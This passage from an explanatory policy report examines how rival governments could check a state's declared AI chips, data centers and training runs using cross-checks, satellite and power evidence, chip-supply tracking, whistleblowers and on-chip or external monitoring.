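A rival can check each line further. If the chips serve a model with 1 trillion parameters at 10% utilization, 0.8 billion hours is enough for about 390 billion tokens a day. That is a plausible 3,900 tokens each for 100 million users. If there are only a million users, it is 390,000 each, and a rival could fairly ask who or what was using so many.

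Electricity use provides a check on reported idle time. The three sites would use 3.9 terawatt-hours a year if they always drew their full 450 MW. At the usual 60% to 80% of capacity, they would use 2.4 to 3.2 terawatt-hours. A state that paid for 3.8 terawatt-hours but reported that half its chips stood idle would need to explain the mismatch.

These checks have a wide margin of error, mainly because utilization varies. Baker and colleagues put it anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. If the registered runs achieved 50% utilization, they took about 0.84 billion hours, but a state that reported 30% could claim they took 1.40 billion. The difference is more than twice what the smallest site supplies in a year.

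A state that lies carefully could make all the entries agree. To hide the smallest site, it would subtract 30,000 H100-equivalents, 45 MW and the matching expenses, and the remaining figures would still add up. Comparing entries therefore works well for catching honest mistakes and lies that different agencies failed to coordinate, but catching a well-coordinated lie takes evidence that the state doesn't control.

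### What a 3% miscount could hide

A 3% error in the state's chip count would be 9,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, enough for 11 runs at the suggested registration threshold of 10^25 FLOP. To rule out one such run, the count would have to be accurate to about 800 chips, or 0.27%.

A small percentage of a very large stock of chips is enough to be dangerous, as with material unaccounted for in nuclear accounting. But chips are easier to count than plutonium in a pipe, so a 3% error inside a data center would come from poor records, and a recount could correct it. A rival outside the building can't recount the chips, and the error in its own estimates is much larger than 3%.

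The same miscount also becomes more serious over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient every year. If that trend continued, the 9,000 missing chips could do as much training next year as 27,000 can now.

### Satellite and heat images

Epoch AI's study of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia shows how much a small research group can learn from overhead images. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025. A rival with the same images would have had 20 months to ask what the site was for before that building was running.

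In a November 2026 summary of the study, Cottier and Bye report that the campus has three groups of nearly identical three-story buildings. They excluded one group because it had few cooling towers, and powerful AI servers need far more cooling than ordinary ones. Four finished buildings in the other groups had enough cooling for about 286 MW of computing equipment.

Three of the four showed signs of operation. Analysts saw what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower, cars parked outside a building, and colored "ghosts" around cooling fans. These ghosts appear because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, and a turning blade moves in between.

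The chip count is much less certain. Epoch AI relied on a report that about 76% of the area's racks were occupied, and worked out the likely chip models from Huawei's sales. It estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. China could have declared either 40,000 or 140,000 H100-equivalents without contradicting the study, and the 100,000 between those figures could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

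Analysts also already knew about Horinger. Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from news reports, company announcements or databases, and then studies satellite images of it. Satellites are therefore better for measuring a known site than for finding an unknown one. Epoch AI estimates that it has found 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Some data-center designs can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no cooling equipment that is obvious from above.

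Analysts can misread what they see. When Epoch AI mistook one type of cooling unit for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its model estimated 1.5 gigawatts of power for a building, which was unrealistic for its size. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images, so a government without its own specialists couldn't easily repeat the work.

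Epoch AI sometimes uses heat images from drones to tell whether a data center is running. A rival government could hardly fly drones over a foreign data center, but Baker and colleagues suggest that infrared images from satellites or aircraft could help find hidden sites. They treat all such images as a supplement to other methods because a determined state could evade detection.

### Power supply and public records

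A large site also leaves traces in its electricity grid connection and in official records. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources of evidence on power, including substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Several rough sources that agree are more convincing than one, especially if different people produced them for different purposes.

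This evidence is easier to collect in some countries than in others. American local governments often publish air-quality permits that list a site's backup generators, but many governments publish much less. Outsiders could therefore check an American declaration more easily than a Chinese one, which gives the United States a reason to ask China for more detail in return.

Research on China is improving, however. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centers with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, including many that do little or no AI work. They found that published estimates of the country's capacity differed by a factor of 15, so almost any national total China declared would have matched one of them.

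### Why following chips may work better than looking for sites

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* argues that governments should focus on chips and treat the search for secret data centers as a backup. One reason is that distributed training lets a state do without conspicuous sites. Another is that most data centers contain no AI chips, so inspecting every large one would waste effort. Fewer than 20 factories make the necessary chips, and a rival that knew how many chips left those factories could ask where each batch went, even if the state had spread the chips across many buildings.

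In principle, a rival could then account for chips the way inspectors account for nuclear material. Suppose the fictional state began the year with 250,000 H100-equivalents, received 75,000 and scrapped 5,000. It should have 320,000. If it declared 300,000, the rival would know that 20,000 were missing, even if it hadn't found any hidden buildings.

Published sales estimates already allow a rough comparison between the chips a state declares and the chips sold. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 Ascend 910Bs by the end of March 2026. Horinger accounted for about 11% of the 910Cs. Huawei had therefore made more than enough chips to fill the site, but this isn't independent proof that they are there, because the study used the same sales figures to work out which chips the buildings held. If China declared that all its sites together held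 only 500,000 910Cs, a rival could ask where the other 400,000 or so were. Some might be in storage, awaiting installation or abroad.

The supply of chip components can help set an upper limit on how many AI chips a state could be hiding. Huawei's AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing capacity as Nvidia. A rival that trusted this estimate could rule out a very large secret stock of Huawei chips, but not a modest one.

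The case for tracking chips is strongest where the rival or its allies can see the sales records. Washington can ask Nvidia about its customers, but it has no such access to Huawei's, and smuggled chips disappear from the legal records. A search for chips inside China would also miss the computing power that China rents abroad. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported in October 2026 that China's remote access to foreign cloud services amounts to about a million H100s in 2026 and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity.

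Looking for sites is still worthwhile, because sales records can show that chips are missing, while images and power records may suggest where to look.

### Staff, whistleblowers and intelligence

People can reveal things that neither images nor invoices show, such as an unregistered run at a declared site. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors credited on three well-known models:

| Model | Core contributors | All named contributors |
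|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 |

These lists probably leave out many people who might notice a hidden program, such as builders, maintenance and security staff, chip suppliers, lawyers and purchasing officers.

If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of revealing a secret program in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 94%. With 30 carefully chosen people, it would fall to 26%. Real people don't act independently, since fear or loyalty can keep a whole group silent, so these figures only show how much the size of the group matters. The group may shrink as AI does more of the research, although a large site would still need people to build and maintain it.

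Employees can report a false entry only if they know what their government declared. An engineer at the fictional state's smallest site would see the public total of three sites but not the confidential list of coordinates, and might wrongly assume that the list included the site. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees privately view the claims about their own work, in a room that both sides supervise. They also propose regular in-person meetings with the people checking the declaration, anonymous reporting, and rewards that depend on independent confirmation.

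Such a program would need the declaring state's consent, which a state with something to hide would be slow to give. Existing whistleblower laws would not replace it if they treat disclosure to a foreign government as espionage. A domestic auditor with access to classified work could hear complaints instead, but a rival state would have to trust that auditor.

Intelligence agencies do not need such consent to recruit sources, intercept communications or break into computers. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. How well agencies gather such information about AI is not public. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attempts an outside count of Chinese computing and expresses only the hope that the US government secretly has a credible count.

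Several weak sources of evidence can add up to a fairly strong one. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has a hidden program, and that satellites, chip records and human sources each have an independent 50% chance of revealing it. Finding nothing in all three would lower the rival's estimate to about 3%, compared with 11% after a single search. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a state that hides a program well from one source may hide it well from all of them. But hiding a program can also create new evidence, since every extra precaution involves more people, purchases or contractors.

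### What would need inspectors or monitoring devices

Outside evidence gives little information about what the chips at a known site are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could check this. They designed each layer to cover the whole task, so that the others still work if one fails.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Already common, but probably not secure enough |
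| Network taps | Devices record a sample of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and analysts compare them with the declared work | Simple sensors, but unsolved problems in interpreting them |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start quickly, with uncertain results |
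| Interviews | Inspectors question staff on agreed subjects | Could start quickly, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect their own evidence | In use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Security features in chips would give the clearest view, but they are hard to repair. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024. A flaw in the hardware itself may require replacing the chips, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. A rival might also suspect that the chipmaker had helped the declaring state weaken these features.

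External devices avoid some of these problems because both sides could examine the design, and many versions would fit onto existing chips. Accurate measurement might require one device per chip, which would be 300,000 devices for the fictional state. One per rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

Inspectors could also check a registered training run by repeating randomly chosen parts of it and seeing whether they get the same results. They would need a computing cluster that both governments trusted, since the state would have to load its model and data onto it. *Mechanisms* says that building such a cluster might take years of collaboration.

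This research has received little funding. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for devices that would attach to chips and enforce rules or check compliance with them, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for similar hardware. *Mechanisms* estimated that one version could be designed and tested in under two years, a more optimistic forecast than Patell and Guest's.

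Ordinary inspections are much closer to being ready. If a state granted access, inspectors could count its chips and install security cameras immediately, according to *Mechanisms*. This would test the site and chip lists but not the register. Inspections would also make a voluntary declaration more like an arms-control agreement, so a state might first invite inspectors to one large commercial site and leave its military sites for later.

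### How to ask about a discrepancy

Most discrepancies would probably have innocent explanations. If a rival used Epoch AI's method on 50 honestly declared sites, about ten of its power estimates would be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. If half of those errors were overestimates, about five sites would appear to use more than 1.4 times their declared power. A rival that treated all five as violations could ruin the exchange in its first year.

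The first step should therefore be a routine question about a particular entry. A rival might write that the site declared at 180 MW appears to have cooling for 300 MW, and ask what the extra capacity is for. The state could answer that it had installed cooling for a future expansion, that ordinary servers occupy one of the buildings, or that the rival had misidentified the equipment. Each answer would give the rival something else to check, such as the growth plan or a delivery date.

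Public research can help a government that hesitates to question a declaration for fear of exposing its sources. The government could base its question on a commercial satellite image or Epoch AI's estimate, even if its own spies had raised the suspicion.

If the answer doesn't settle the matter, Baker and colleagues suggest a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks, and in extreme cases a temporary shutdown of the suspect computers or partial penalties. A pledge without inspectors would oblige the state only to answer questions, but to clear its name it could also recount the chips at one site, show delivery records, or invite a technical team to visit. Similarly, when accounts of nuclear material don't match, the IAEA repeats the physical inventory despite the expense.

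Checking a correction against the other evidence can help distinguish a mistake from a lie. Suppose the fictional state finds that it forgot 6,000 chips in a warehouse. The purchase records should already include the chips, the electricity bills should not show them in use, and the official who signed the chip list should be able to explain the error. A false explanation tends to create new contradictions, as Syria's repeated amendments to its chemical declaration did. The record of past questions and answers would also help, because a single discrepancy may mean very little, but the same kind of error at several sites would be much harder to excuse.
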